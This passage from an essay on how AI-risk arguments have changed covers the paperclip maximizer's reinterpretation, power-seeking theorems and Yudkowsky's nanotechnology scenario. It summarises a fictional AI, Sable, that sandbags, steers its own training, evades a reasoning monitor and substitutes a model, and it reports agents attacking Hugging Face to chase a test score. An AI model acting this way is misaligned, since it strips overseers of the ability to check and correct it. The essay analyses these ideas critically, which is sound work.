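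The Alignment Forum also publishes the entry's edit history. Raymond Arnold replaced the paperclips with squiggles in the opening. He explained in a historical note that many people had taken the story to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, and so about outer alignment, when the "originally intended lesson" was about inner alignment. In a second edit, he stopped presenting this as fact and wrote that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. He also revised the credit twice, first from Bostrom to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then to Yudkowsky alone. Ryan Greenblatt later softened the claim about human values.

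The editors left much of the old story in place. Further down, the Alignment Forum entry still has the machine counting paperclips and quotes Bostrom's line about the Earth and space. It also keeps the example of an AI that rearranges everyone's face because its goal is to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness. This example is an outer failure, the kind the historical note calls a misreading.

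Some readers objected that the two names stand for different ideas, and that a common origin doesn't make a literal paperclip maximizer an example of a squiggle maximizer. One of them thought the paperclip version was a good story for newcomers and had never seen an argument that squiggles were a likelier outcome than paperclips or anything else. This complaint is fair, because the new version depends on the claim that training can leave a powerful system with a goal best satisfied by endless copies of something tiny, which needs an argument.

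The early texts give little support to the note about the original lesson. Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 illustrates orthogonality. It mentions paperclips, not squiggles, and does not explain how the AI came to want them. In the same thread he gave the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that maximizes whatever reward it receives and has no training process that could go wrong in the way the new lesson requires. Bostrom's first use of the paperclip example also illustrates orthogonality, and his second, in which the programmers make a mistake, is closest to outer alignment. The missing message might confirm Yudkowsky's memory, but until someone finds it, the inner alignment lesson came later as far as the documents show.

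The inner reading predates the wiki edits, though. In December 2018 Yudkowsky tweeted that the idea had been about a complete failure of alignment, leaving a superintelligence with a goal that "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled". That was more than four years before GPT-4, so he did not come up with this reading to explain away well-behaved chatbots. The wiki edits reinterpret the story, and the only reason the editors gave was that people had misunderstood it.

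The old lesson is still in use. In *Let's make paperclips!*, a blog post online in September 2026, the computer scientist Venkat Arun introduces the maximizer as a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence" and asks readers to imagine giving an AI a single objective, without mentioning squiggles. One post cannot show what most introductions teach, but someone who first read the story in 2026 could still easily learn the version that the wiki calls a misinterpretation.

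### Understanding what people want, and caring about it

In the outer version, the danger is a machine that takes "make paperclips" too literally, so a chatbot that grasps what people mean looks like evidence against it. Matthew Barnett (2023) made this case at length in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should conclude from GPT-4 that alignment was easier than they had thought.

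Barnett's argument was about a problem that MIRI called *value identification*, which is to produce an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. This is separate from getting an AI to understand human values or care about them. Barnett agreed that people at MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. An AI that understands values might still lie about them or say nothing, but GPT-4 usually gives reasonable answers when someone asks whether an outcome is good, and it usually does what its users intend. Barnett therefore thought that engineers were close to having such a function. They would still have to build a machine that cared about maximizing it.

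Barnett cited MIRI's own talks and essays to show that MIRI had considered this step hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from a burning building but fails to ask for everything else they want, such as her safety.

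The replies from MIRI's side relied on the distinction between an AI knowing human values and caring about them. Soares recalled people arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, look at some humans and work out what it needed to know about their values, "but the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and called this an update to some of their models. Yudkowsky added a disclaimer to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. One LessWrong reviewer thought the disclaimer implausibly denied that the essay was a parable about AI. Another complained that it reduced a rich story to a narrow point about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length needed to describe them completely.

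A passage Barnett quotes from MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports both sides. It describes a superintelligence that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects, because the written goal left out everything its designers took for granted. It also warns that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal must still be built to pursue it. MIRI's distinction between understanding a goal and pursuing it therefore predates GPT-4. But MIRI had also treated specifying the goal as a serious unsolved problem, and language models were an encouraging development on that problem.

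About a year later, Barnett stood by his conclusion but admitted he had been "too careless" with his language, and he restated his main point. He wrote that around 2015, many people on LessWrong expected builders to give an AI a specific goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and expected the AI to follow it to the letter, whatever the consequences. Current language models usually do what the user meant, so he considered that worry misguided as applied to them.

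Thorstad tried a version of this on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no, because its goal would be to save lives, not to cause unnecessary harm. The answer shows that GPT-4o understood the unstated limits of the request. But it is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do, since talking about a hypothetical case is much easier than keeping to those limits during a long task.

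In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though many of them recognised that this was outside their task, so misunderstanding can't explain the attack. It fits MIRI's reply better than the story of the over-literal broom, although the agents were pursuing a test score, a far more limited goal than filling the universe with squiggles.

### The power-seeking theorem

Some defenders of the wider argument for AI risk don't think it depends much on which lesson people draw from the paperclip maximizer. Adamczewski and others had charged that arguments for AI risk have drifted. Joe Carlsmith answered this charge in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), writing that for him the basic thrust had been "pretty constant". The thrust was that advanced agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have default incentives to disempower people.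 This argument covers both inner and outer failures, but it relies on instrumental convergence to explain why agents would have those incentives.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized part of that premise. They modeled the world as a *Markov decision process*, a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A *reward function* gives every state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time. Turner and colleagues kept the states, actions and probabilities fixed, varied the reward function, and asked what optimal policies tend to have in common, whereas the usual task is to find the best policy for one reward function.

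Suppose a machine stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a room with two spots and can stay in either of them forever. Give these three final states rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and let the machine be patient enough that only its final state matters. There are six possible orders. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and going right is optimal in the other four. With *n* spots in the room, shutdown is best in only 1/(*n* + 1) of the orders. "Most reward functions" in the theorem refers to this kind of count, in which we take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and see how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

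Power has an exact definition too. It is the average, over reward functions, of how well the machine could do from where it stands:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the machine can collect starting from state *s*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for machines that give more weight to later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the state the machine is already in, because the machine can't control it. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a spot in the two-spot room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

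Turner and colleagues proved that one state has more power than another, for most reward functions, if it offers a relabelled copy of the other's options plus some useful extra ones. Under somewhat stricter conditions, the action that keeps more options open is also optimal for most reward functions. In *Pac-Man*, for example, a patient player would avoid dying under most reward functions, even ones nothing like the real scoring system, because death leads to a single final screen while staying alive leads to thousands of possibilities.

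The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the machine can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers do not pick rewards at random. The paperclip story depends on their conjecture, which they did not prove, that very patient optimal machines would also gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

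Thorstad thinks the gap between the theorem and a catastrophe is wide. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point with her remark about fetching coffee. To close the gap, someone must show that machines would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would disempower humanity to get it.

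His neatest objection is to counting states. He replaces the shutdown state with a place he calls Dreamland, which has many harmless states, such as counting sheep, and no exit. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland ten times out of twelve, so most reward functions lead the machine to go there. If that reasoning is sound, engineers have an easy way to make machines safe. If it isn't, because a clever machine would regard all of Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what machines will do.

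Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring the theorem closer to real training. They assumed that an agent learns a goal consistent with the rewards it received during training. Under some simplifying assumptions, the agent was still likely to have an incentive to avoid shutdown. This approach removes the unrealistic step of shuffling every possible reward, but the result still depends on how training selects among the goals consistent with those rewards.

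### Turner's second thoughts

Alex Turner, the theorem's lead author, came to think that people should not use it as evidence about the systems companies train. On the podcast AXRP (September 2021), he already called maximizing an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for the kind of AI people should want. When he introduced a sequel that dropped the requirement of optimal behaviour, he wrote that the first paper had mistakenly treated reward as what a trained system aims at, and had made that mistake "super strongly".

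Turner (2024) was bluntest in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a memo posted on LessWrong on 5 March 2024. He said he had been misled by the idea that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, creates systems that seek reward: "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems." In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers that made them.

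His technical reason was that, in current methods, reward controls how strongly training adjusts a network after each action, and it doesn't follow that the finished network will pursue reward or any other single goal. Nobody can predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities, either. Turner's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. Almost all functions that get those sums right fail on the other hundred million or so, yet the network learned to add. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, and the theorem's count leaves this out.

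Turner did not withdraw the proof. He said he was still proud of the paper and thought it well written within its scope, but he added disclaimers about reward to an updated version. The memo is also narrower than its title suggests. It mainly disputes the idea that a language model with ordinary training will start scheming of its own accord, and it explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Turner still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects.

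## Killing everyone with molecular machines: the nanotechnology scenario

Unlike the paperclip maximizer, which is about a machine's possible goals, the best-known nanotechnology scenario is about what a machine might be able to do. Its premises are about chemistry and physics, so specialists can check them. The scenario also has a forerunner that its own author publicly set aside.

### Grey goo

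K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought molecular nanotechnology to a wide audience. The term refers to hypothetical machinery that builds things by placing atoms or molecules one at a time. A single tiny machine can't build much, so Drexler imagined machines that first build copies of themselves. He also imagined people losing control of them. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, "tough omnivorous 'bacteria'" spread like pollen, out-compete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days. This scenario became known as grey goo.

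The speed comes from doubling. A replicator a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. If it and all its copies replicate every hour and never run short of anything, after 100 hours there are 2¹⁰⁰ replicators, which together weigh about a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of everything alive on Earth.

Eighteen years after the book, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that factories that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to make things with molecular precision. Nobody would therefore have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator needs. Drexler wanted people to picture a desktop machine instead, about as mobile as a printer.

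Drexler withdrew the scenario without conceding the physics. The chemist Richard Smalley had disputed in a public debate that such machines could work, but Drexler maintained that no physical law forbids runaway replication. He also stood by his decision to describe a worst case, since he thought it irresponsible to advertise only the benefits. He did regret the catchy name "grey goo". He wrote that researchers in unrelated fields had tried so hard to dissociate themselves from it that some ended up denying that the original ideas were possible. A duller label, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", would have attracted less attention.

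GiveWell, which evaluates charities, likewise concluded in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that someone would have to design such replicators deliberately, and that it was highly uncertain whether anyone could. That is reassuring about industrial accidents, but less so about a hostile superintelligence, which might have a reason to do the work that no manufacturer would bother with.

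### Diamondoid bacteria

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a superintelligence with internet access gets an unwitting person to help it build a tiny factory out of proteins. The factory makes tougher machines, called "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone within the same second. Yudkowsky had been telling versions of this story for about a decade, but the name "diamondoid bacteria" seems to date only from a tweet of his in September 2021.

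In Yudkowsky's scenario, the molecular machines both kill people and give the AI its own manufacturing. Forum users suggested that he use an engineered pandemic instead, which more people would find believable. Yudkowsky answered that a pandemic would not be enough, because an AI needs its own manufacturing before it can safely kill the people who keep its computers running. His model for this was algae, which are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves. An AI that could redesign algae to build computers would no longer need human industry.

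Yudkowsky's confidence that the scenario is a lower bound comes from theoretical studies, above all Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a later study, Robert Freitas's 1998 theoretical design for an artificial red blood cell. Freitas calculated that a diamond or sapphire-like shell one micron across could withstand 100,000 atmospheres of pressure. At a hundredth of that pressure, the cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think Freitas's exact design might well fail, but they cite it to show how far biology is from the physical limits.

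A calculation like Freitas's can show that an object would work if it existed. The first detailed rebuttal addressed a separate question, whether anyone could make one.

### What building with diamond would take

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal searched for "diamondoid bacteria" in Google Scholar and found nothing. The closest research was on *diamondoid mechanosynthesis*, which uses a very fine tip to push atoms or molecules into place on a diamond-like solid until they bond. Freitas and Ralph Merkle had led the Nanofactory Collaboration, an effort to develop this technique, since the early 2000s. They planned to assemble complex structures in bulk by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030.

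titotal worked through one of the group's papers, which simulates about the simplest task a nanofactory would have to perform: put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave it there. In everyday life a bricklayer holds a brick by friction and then lets go. Single atoms don't offer a grip like that, so the tip has to bond to its cargo and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compared this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one, gluing the brick to the wall, and ripping your hand away.

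When the tip lowers the carbon pair onto the surface, the energy falls by about 3 electronvolts (a unit suited to single atoms), so this step should happen readily. Pulling the tip away without the pair is harder because it requires getting over a barrier of about 5 electronvolts. Tearing the pair back off the surface, which undoes the step, takes less energy. In the simulations, a tip with germanium atoms at its end failed four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tip succeeded every time in a better simulation. titotal found this hard to believe, but admitted to not knowing enough about that kind of simulation to judge it.

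The tips also interfere with one another. Two tips that meet end to end can fuse, and a tip that brushes against another's side can pull off a hydrogen atom, which ruins it. A factory would need huge numbers of tips working close together.

The laboratory work stopped earlier than this. The collaboration's only experimental team was Philip Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham, and he told titotal what happened. After ten months the team had a few blurry microscope images of a diamond surface, and it gave up on diamond. Without a clear image, researchers can't tell whether a carbon pair has stuck to the surface. One problem was repairing the microscope's tip. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team moved to silicon and got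 a tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch there, but nobody in the project ever placed carbon atoms on diamond.

Moriarty thought the world was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. He said that more than thirty years after IBM researchers used a microscope tip to spell out the company's initials in single atoms, nobody had used such a tip to build even a crude three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that, at the 2023 pace of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they ever came, and would probably not be made of diamond.

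None of this proves the machines impossible, and titotal said so explicitly. The failure of one underfunded project with a single experimental team is weak evidence about the limits of engineering, but better evidence about the kind of obstacle that theory misses. Researchers had published a dozen or so papers on tip designs without warning that the surface would be nearly impossible to see.

### Could a superintelligence skip the experiments?

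Defenders of the scenario can accept everything Moriarty said, because they assume a builder much smarter than the researchers in a university laboratory. One commenter asked titotal whether a million superintelligences could build the molecular machines within a few years. The commenter gave even odds that they would build some kind of extremely powerful nanofactory, but only about 5% that it would use diamond. titotal put the chance of the diamond version between 0 and 10%, but was more than 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible.

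They nearly agreed about diamond and physics, but they disagreed about how much the builders could learn without waiting for laboratory results. Nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for a large group of atoms, so chemists use approximations. With common methods, computing time grows as the third or fourth power of the system's size, so a system twice as large takes 8 to 16 times as long to calculate. The errors can also be larger than the energy differences that determine whether an atom stays on the surface or comes away with the tip. AlphaFold 2, Yudkowsky's example of AI overcoming such doubts, was trained on well over a hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and no comparable collection exists for building with diamond.

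*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, a forum post, argues that an AI would need good laboratories to run experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed. Yudkowsky and Soares instead think such engineering is mostly a problem that can be solved by thinking, and they do not expect testing to take very long.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *T₀* be the time humans would need, *e* the share of it that consists of experiments nobody can hurry, and *s* the factor by which the AI speeds up everything else. The AI then needs

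*T* = *T₀* × (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*).

Yudkowsky and Soares say a superintelligence could think 10,000 times faster than people. With that figure for *s* and titotal's 60 years for *T₀*, the project still takes 30 years if half of the work is experiment that faster thinking cannot speed up. If only one percent is, the project takes about seven months. A superintelligence could also shorten the experimental part by running many laboratories at once. titotal replied that someone would first have to build those laboratories, with human help and ordinary tools, and that people might notice. Neither side has measured *e*, and stories about past inventions do not help much, because both sides can cite them. The commenter said that a cautious engineer in 1600 would have dismissed flying machines. titotal answered that "at least a hundred years off" would have been a correct forecast in 1600.

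### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

Yudkowsky briefly joined the discussion and endorsed another commenter's reply. He wrote that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to assemble diamond atom by atom. The new term referred to the same machine. The commenter had suggested a different substitute to titotal, "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", which titotal much preferred because it claimed no more than the person using it believed.

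titotal thought the new name was worse than the old one. A *covalent bond* is one in which atoms share electrons. It is the most common bond in organic chemistry, and every living bacterium is full of them. Some weeks later titotal published a second rebuttal, tracing the underlying claim through 15 years of Yudkowsky's writing and a TED talk. In most versions, he contrasted proteins, which weak forces hold together like static cling, with stronger machines that would use covalent bonds instead.

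These are titotal's approximate figures for the energy needed to break the main types of bond, in kilojoules per mole (about 6 × 10²³ bonds).

| Type of bond | Approximate energy | What it does in a protein |
|---|---|---|
| Covalent | Hundreds | Links the whole chain, and sometimes ties distant parts of it together through sulphur atoms |
| Ionic | 170 to 1,500 | Attracts oppositely charged side groups |
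| Hydrogen | About 10 | Pins stretches of the chain into sheets and coils |
| Van der Waals | 0.4 to 4 | Draws together atoms that lie close to each other |

A protein begins as a chain of amino acids in which every bond is covalent. Weaker forces matter when the chain then folds. titotal counted the bonds in a diagram of a folded sheet, found that about 90% were covalent and 10% were hydrogen bonds, and concluded that proteins are "primarily" held together by covalent bonds.

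An organic chemist who uses the name skillissuer checked the post and broadly agreed with it, but did not think that counting bonds meant much. In water, a protein's folded shape depends mostly on hydrogen bonds and on the tendency of oily parts to avoid water, which isn't strictly a bond. Yudkowsky was therefore right that weak interactions keep many proteins in shape, though he had named the wrong ones. The proteins that bear loads, such as collagen and keratin, have covalent strands running their full length. Weak bonds also add up. Breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes about 300 kilojoules per mole, roughly the same as breaking thirty hydrogen bonds. When a long strand embedded in a fibre is pulled, it may therefore snap before it slides out.

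titotal added the chemist's comments to the post in full and marked several edits. One warned that the type of bond alone can mislead, because the number also matters. Another admitted that the original summary was "a little muddled" and replaced it with one that treated the chain and its folded shape separately. The critic had revised a technical claim after a specialist checked it, and left the old wording visible so that readers could compare the two.

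Yudkowsky defended his meaning by arguing that a material is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with Scotch tape have the strength of the tape. He said he had never meant that proteins contain no covalent bonds. He wanted to give a general audience a first reason why living tissue is weaker than diamond, so that they would not assume that nature makes things weaker in exchange for being alive. He argued that evolution favours weak bonds because a small mutation in a loosely folded protein often produces a slightly different protein that still works. However, he said he would retire one sentence, which had biology sticking to "ionic bonds and static cling", because it was badly put and ignored lignin, a strongly bonded substance in wood.

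Readers with relevant training disagreed about how bad the error was. A computational protein engineer called the static cling picture "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact" but thought it was a good analogy and had understood what Yudkowsky meant. Someone with a chemistry degree thought Yudkowsky had most likely misunderstood the subject.

His defence prompted a third rebuttal, *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, in which a writer called bhauth pointed out that the force needed to break a bond depends on how steeply the bond's energy changes as it stretches, so bond energies alone do not determine strength. Large pieces of any material also fail at their cracks. Films of manufactured diamond a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at between 230 and 410 megapascals, and some wood is as strong for its weight as large diamonds.

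bhauth's most damaging point concerned how the machines might get started. Yudkowsky saw little reason to think that enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells, could not make diamond. The difficulty, according to bhauth, is that growing diamond means attaching a carbon atom to one that already has three rigid bonds, and this requires fiercely reactive intermediates that an enzyme cannot stabilise. A biochemist in the comments suggested a possible route, heard the explanation, and agreed that it would be "VERY hard". If that is right, a factory made of protein can't simply turn out diamond parts, and the AI in the scenario needs another material or several more intermediate machines.

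Most of the dispute about strength is irrelevant. Even if Yudkowsky is entirely right that flesh is weaker than diamond, parasites already get through flesh without diamond, and people have made diamond for decades without being able to build a self-copying machine from it. The comparison supports the claim that better machines are physically possible, which titotal had mostly granted, but it doesn't show how long they would take to build.

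### Where the nanotechnology went in 2025

People sympathetic to Yudkowsky had objected to the example long before titotal did. A forum thread from about 2013, *For FAI: Is "Molecular Nanotechnology" putting our best foot forward?*, asked whether nanotechnology was a good way to introduce people to AI risk. One participant defended it by saying that an AI might use any of a dozen powerful technologies and nanotechnology was "just one example". Another, who had been 27 when *Engines of Creation* came out, complained that nobody held Drexler accountable for what he had written in the 1980s. In the later exchange about pandemics, a commenter who had tried fewer than ten listeners reported more success with a story in which a disease leaves the AI a small captive workforce to maintain its machines.

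*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* took a route closer to that one. The fictional company Galvanic trains Sable, a reasoning model with a long-term memory, and sets it to work on many mathematical problems. According to the extracts that AI in Context published with its list of changes, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back because a proof would attract attention. Instead, it solves a few lesser problems in a way that steers its next round of training. Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic, where the company is preparing a smaller model, and substitute one of Sable's choosing. Sable also builds obedient, narrower versions of itself, including one that specialises in biomedicine. A global pandemic follows in several waves. The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, describes it as an engineered form of cancer.

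Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately left nanotechnology out of this part. In the nanotechnology supplement, they explain that the takeover does not assume the AI has a general ability to build things with atomic precision. They write that a superintelligence would not need such an overwhelming advantage to win, so their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument".

They did not drop it, however. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page on the book's website, lists the speculative technologies in Chapter 9, where Sable has become a superintelligence. They include artificial versions of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, and "tiny molecular machines", which Yudkowsky and Soares identify as molecular nanotechnology. By this stage Sable is also boiling the oceans to cool its computers and taking stars apart for fuel. The supplement still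 describes the older scenario, in which self-copying machines of "materials like iron or diamond" kill almost everyone at once. Yudkowsky and Soares call nanotechnology their best guess about what a superintelligence could achieve, and think a superintelligence "probably will have" that sort of advantage.

The grey goo scenario also returned. In 2000 Freitas estimated how fast sunlight-powered replicators could consume the biosphere, and the supplement gives his result as less than three days. Yudkowsky and Soares consider one of his assumptions false, which he took from *Nanosystems*: that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. They allow anything from three hours to thirty days. They do not discuss Drexler's reason for abandoning the scenario, which was that no manufacturer would want such a machine. They could easily answer that the builder in their scenario is an AI, not a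 manufacturer.

The authors repaired the takeover part of the scenario by using a premise that fewer specialists dispute, but they defended the nanotechnology in the ending and the supplement. Although the change came about two years after titotal's posts, they justify it by what the argument needs. They may simply have wanted a story that would not lose readers over chemistry. Moving the machines to the end does make the plot stronger, because by then Sable has had time and resources to run experiments and no longer depends on a secret leap from protein to diamond.

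The chemistry changed as well. The supplement says that static cling mostly holds proteins together "as they fold up", a qualification missing from the TED talk. The authors now describe wood, bone and nails as exceptions, and they acknowledge in separate footnotes that the chain itself is covalent and that diamond is more fragile than iron. These changes closely match the objections, and Yudkowsky's promise to retire the sentence about ionic bonds shows that criticism caused at least some of the rewording. But the supplement still attributes the folding to van der Waals forces, whereas the chemist had named hydrogen bonds and the avoidance of water.

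The website is less consistent about what kind of claim the story makes. *Resources for Part II* says the scenario "isn't a prediction" and warns that a few plausible choices in a row make any particular path very unlikely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each, for instance, all come true about 11% of the time. Yet the authors call the ending their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They reconcile the two by treating the technologies they name as speculative, while considering it easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits. A chemist can challenge the claims about specific technologies but will have trouble finding anything to test in the prediction about physical limits.

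### The video's changes

AI in Context made different changes when it turned the Sable story into a video. The eight main changes it lists concern the AI rather than the chemistry. The video replaced Sable's wordless reasoning and single mind, and also changed how much thinking Sable does. In the book, Sable works through more than a trillion strings of numbers in sixteen hours. If each string were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to get through them.

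The video also changed how Sable escapes Galvanic's control. In the book, Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving problems so that training will strengthen them, whereas in the video it directly alters its own weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The book's Sable also avoids triggering an alarm that had worked on earlier models, because its thoughts have drifted into a kind of language the alarm was not built to recognise.

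AI in Context gave a reason for each of its eight changes. It cited similarity to current systems for six of them, and for five of those it also cited simplicity. But the changes also create problems for the scenario. The revised Sable reasons in words, so the fictional company that made it may be able to read its plans and has a better chance of catching it.

Still, few revisions are documented this well. The video's page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to the list, which includes page numbers, so viewers can check whether a detail came from the book.

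### What could count against the story?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett and colleagues, complains that the book's claims could survive any evidence, and the history of the nanotechnology scenario partly supports this. Yudkowsky did make a prediction in 1999 that events could contradict, when he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. A few years earlier, Drexler had roughly estimated 2015. Both dates passed without it. Since then the builder in the story has changed from human engineers to a superintelligence, so a failed laboratory project no longer counts against the scenario. Nobody can run the decisive test until a superintelligence exists, and by the book's own account that would be too late.

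Changing the builder had some justification, though. A superintelligence might succeed where people failed, and AlphaFold 2 removed one earlier objection. The book's defence that many routes lead to the same outcome works only if there is an independent case for expecting that outcome. Lawfare's review found that case incomplete. It argued that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not—and perhaps cannot—conclusively settle" how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman system.

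People could test part of the second question in advance. If weaker AI systems begin to cut years of laboratory work in chemistry and materials science to weeks, with few experiments, titotal's case becomes much weaker. If they produce better designs but laboratories remain as slow as before, the lower bound looks less certain. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the testing phase to be short, but they do not say how short, or which result from a weaker system would change their minds.

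## AI 2027: a dated scenario with a public record of its changes

Unlike the nanotechnology scenario, *AI 2027* can be checked against events, because it gives dates and quantities for the developments leading up to the catastrophe. The computer model behind one of the most important dates was also published, and within three months a critic had found errors in it. The *AI 2027* team has since changed its forecasts many times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones, but the story has kept its original timetable.

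### The story and the forecast behind it

"AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the world's best AI models. In early 2026 OpenBrain is automating its coding. By the middle of that year the Chinese government has recognized AI's importance, merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority. During 2027 OpenBrain's AIs go from doing all of the company's programming to being superintelligent. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the AIs kill everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humanity survives. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the other because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome.

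Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had written a similar scenario in 2021, in a blog post describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten introduced the new scenario by recalling how well the old one had held up. Some of the old one's mistakes were dates set too late. American restrictions on chip exports to China and an AI's first victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, well before Kokotajlo had predicted. Almost a million people visited the new scenario's website within weeks of its launch.

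In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, which was 2027 when they began the first draft in January 2024.

The team also published a model of when an AI company would have a *superhuman coder*, to show why 2027 was plausible. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, about thirty times as fast and as cheaply. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters.

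One version of the model extended a trend measured by METR, the evaluation organisation. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests which of the tasks AIs can complete. An AI's 80% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people take, that it completes four times out of five. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need, and calculated when the trend would reach it. Lifland's guess was ten years, and Jurkovic's was one and a half months. The team preferred a second version, in which they forecast when AIs would reach the top of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and then added time for the gaps between doing well on a test and doing the real job.

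Both versions assumed that better AIs would speed up AI research and so bring the date forward. Since nobody knew the right inputs, the program drew them at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen, repeated the calculation many times, and displayed the spread of dates.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

The forecast depended heavily on how the time horizon would grow. The forecasters gave about equal weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time, and *superexponential* growth, which is anything faster. In their superexponential curve, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

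Let the first doubling take time *T*, and let each later doubling take a fraction *r* of the time of the previous one. The first *n* doublings then take

*T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹*T* = *T*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*).

As *n* grows, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *T*/(1 − *r*), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With *r* = 0.9, that time is ten times as long as the first doubling takes. The forecasters' central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so on this curve the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

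One consequence is that the date depends little on how good the coder has to be. If a year has 2,000 working hours, getting from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's month and a half takes about 10 doublings, and getting to Lifland's ten years takes a little over 16. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that is 45 months for Jurkovic and 73 for Lifland, a difference of more than two years. If each doubling is 10% faster than the last, the totals are 29 and 37 months, so Lifland's requirement adds only eight months even though it is eighty times as long.

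### titotal reads the code

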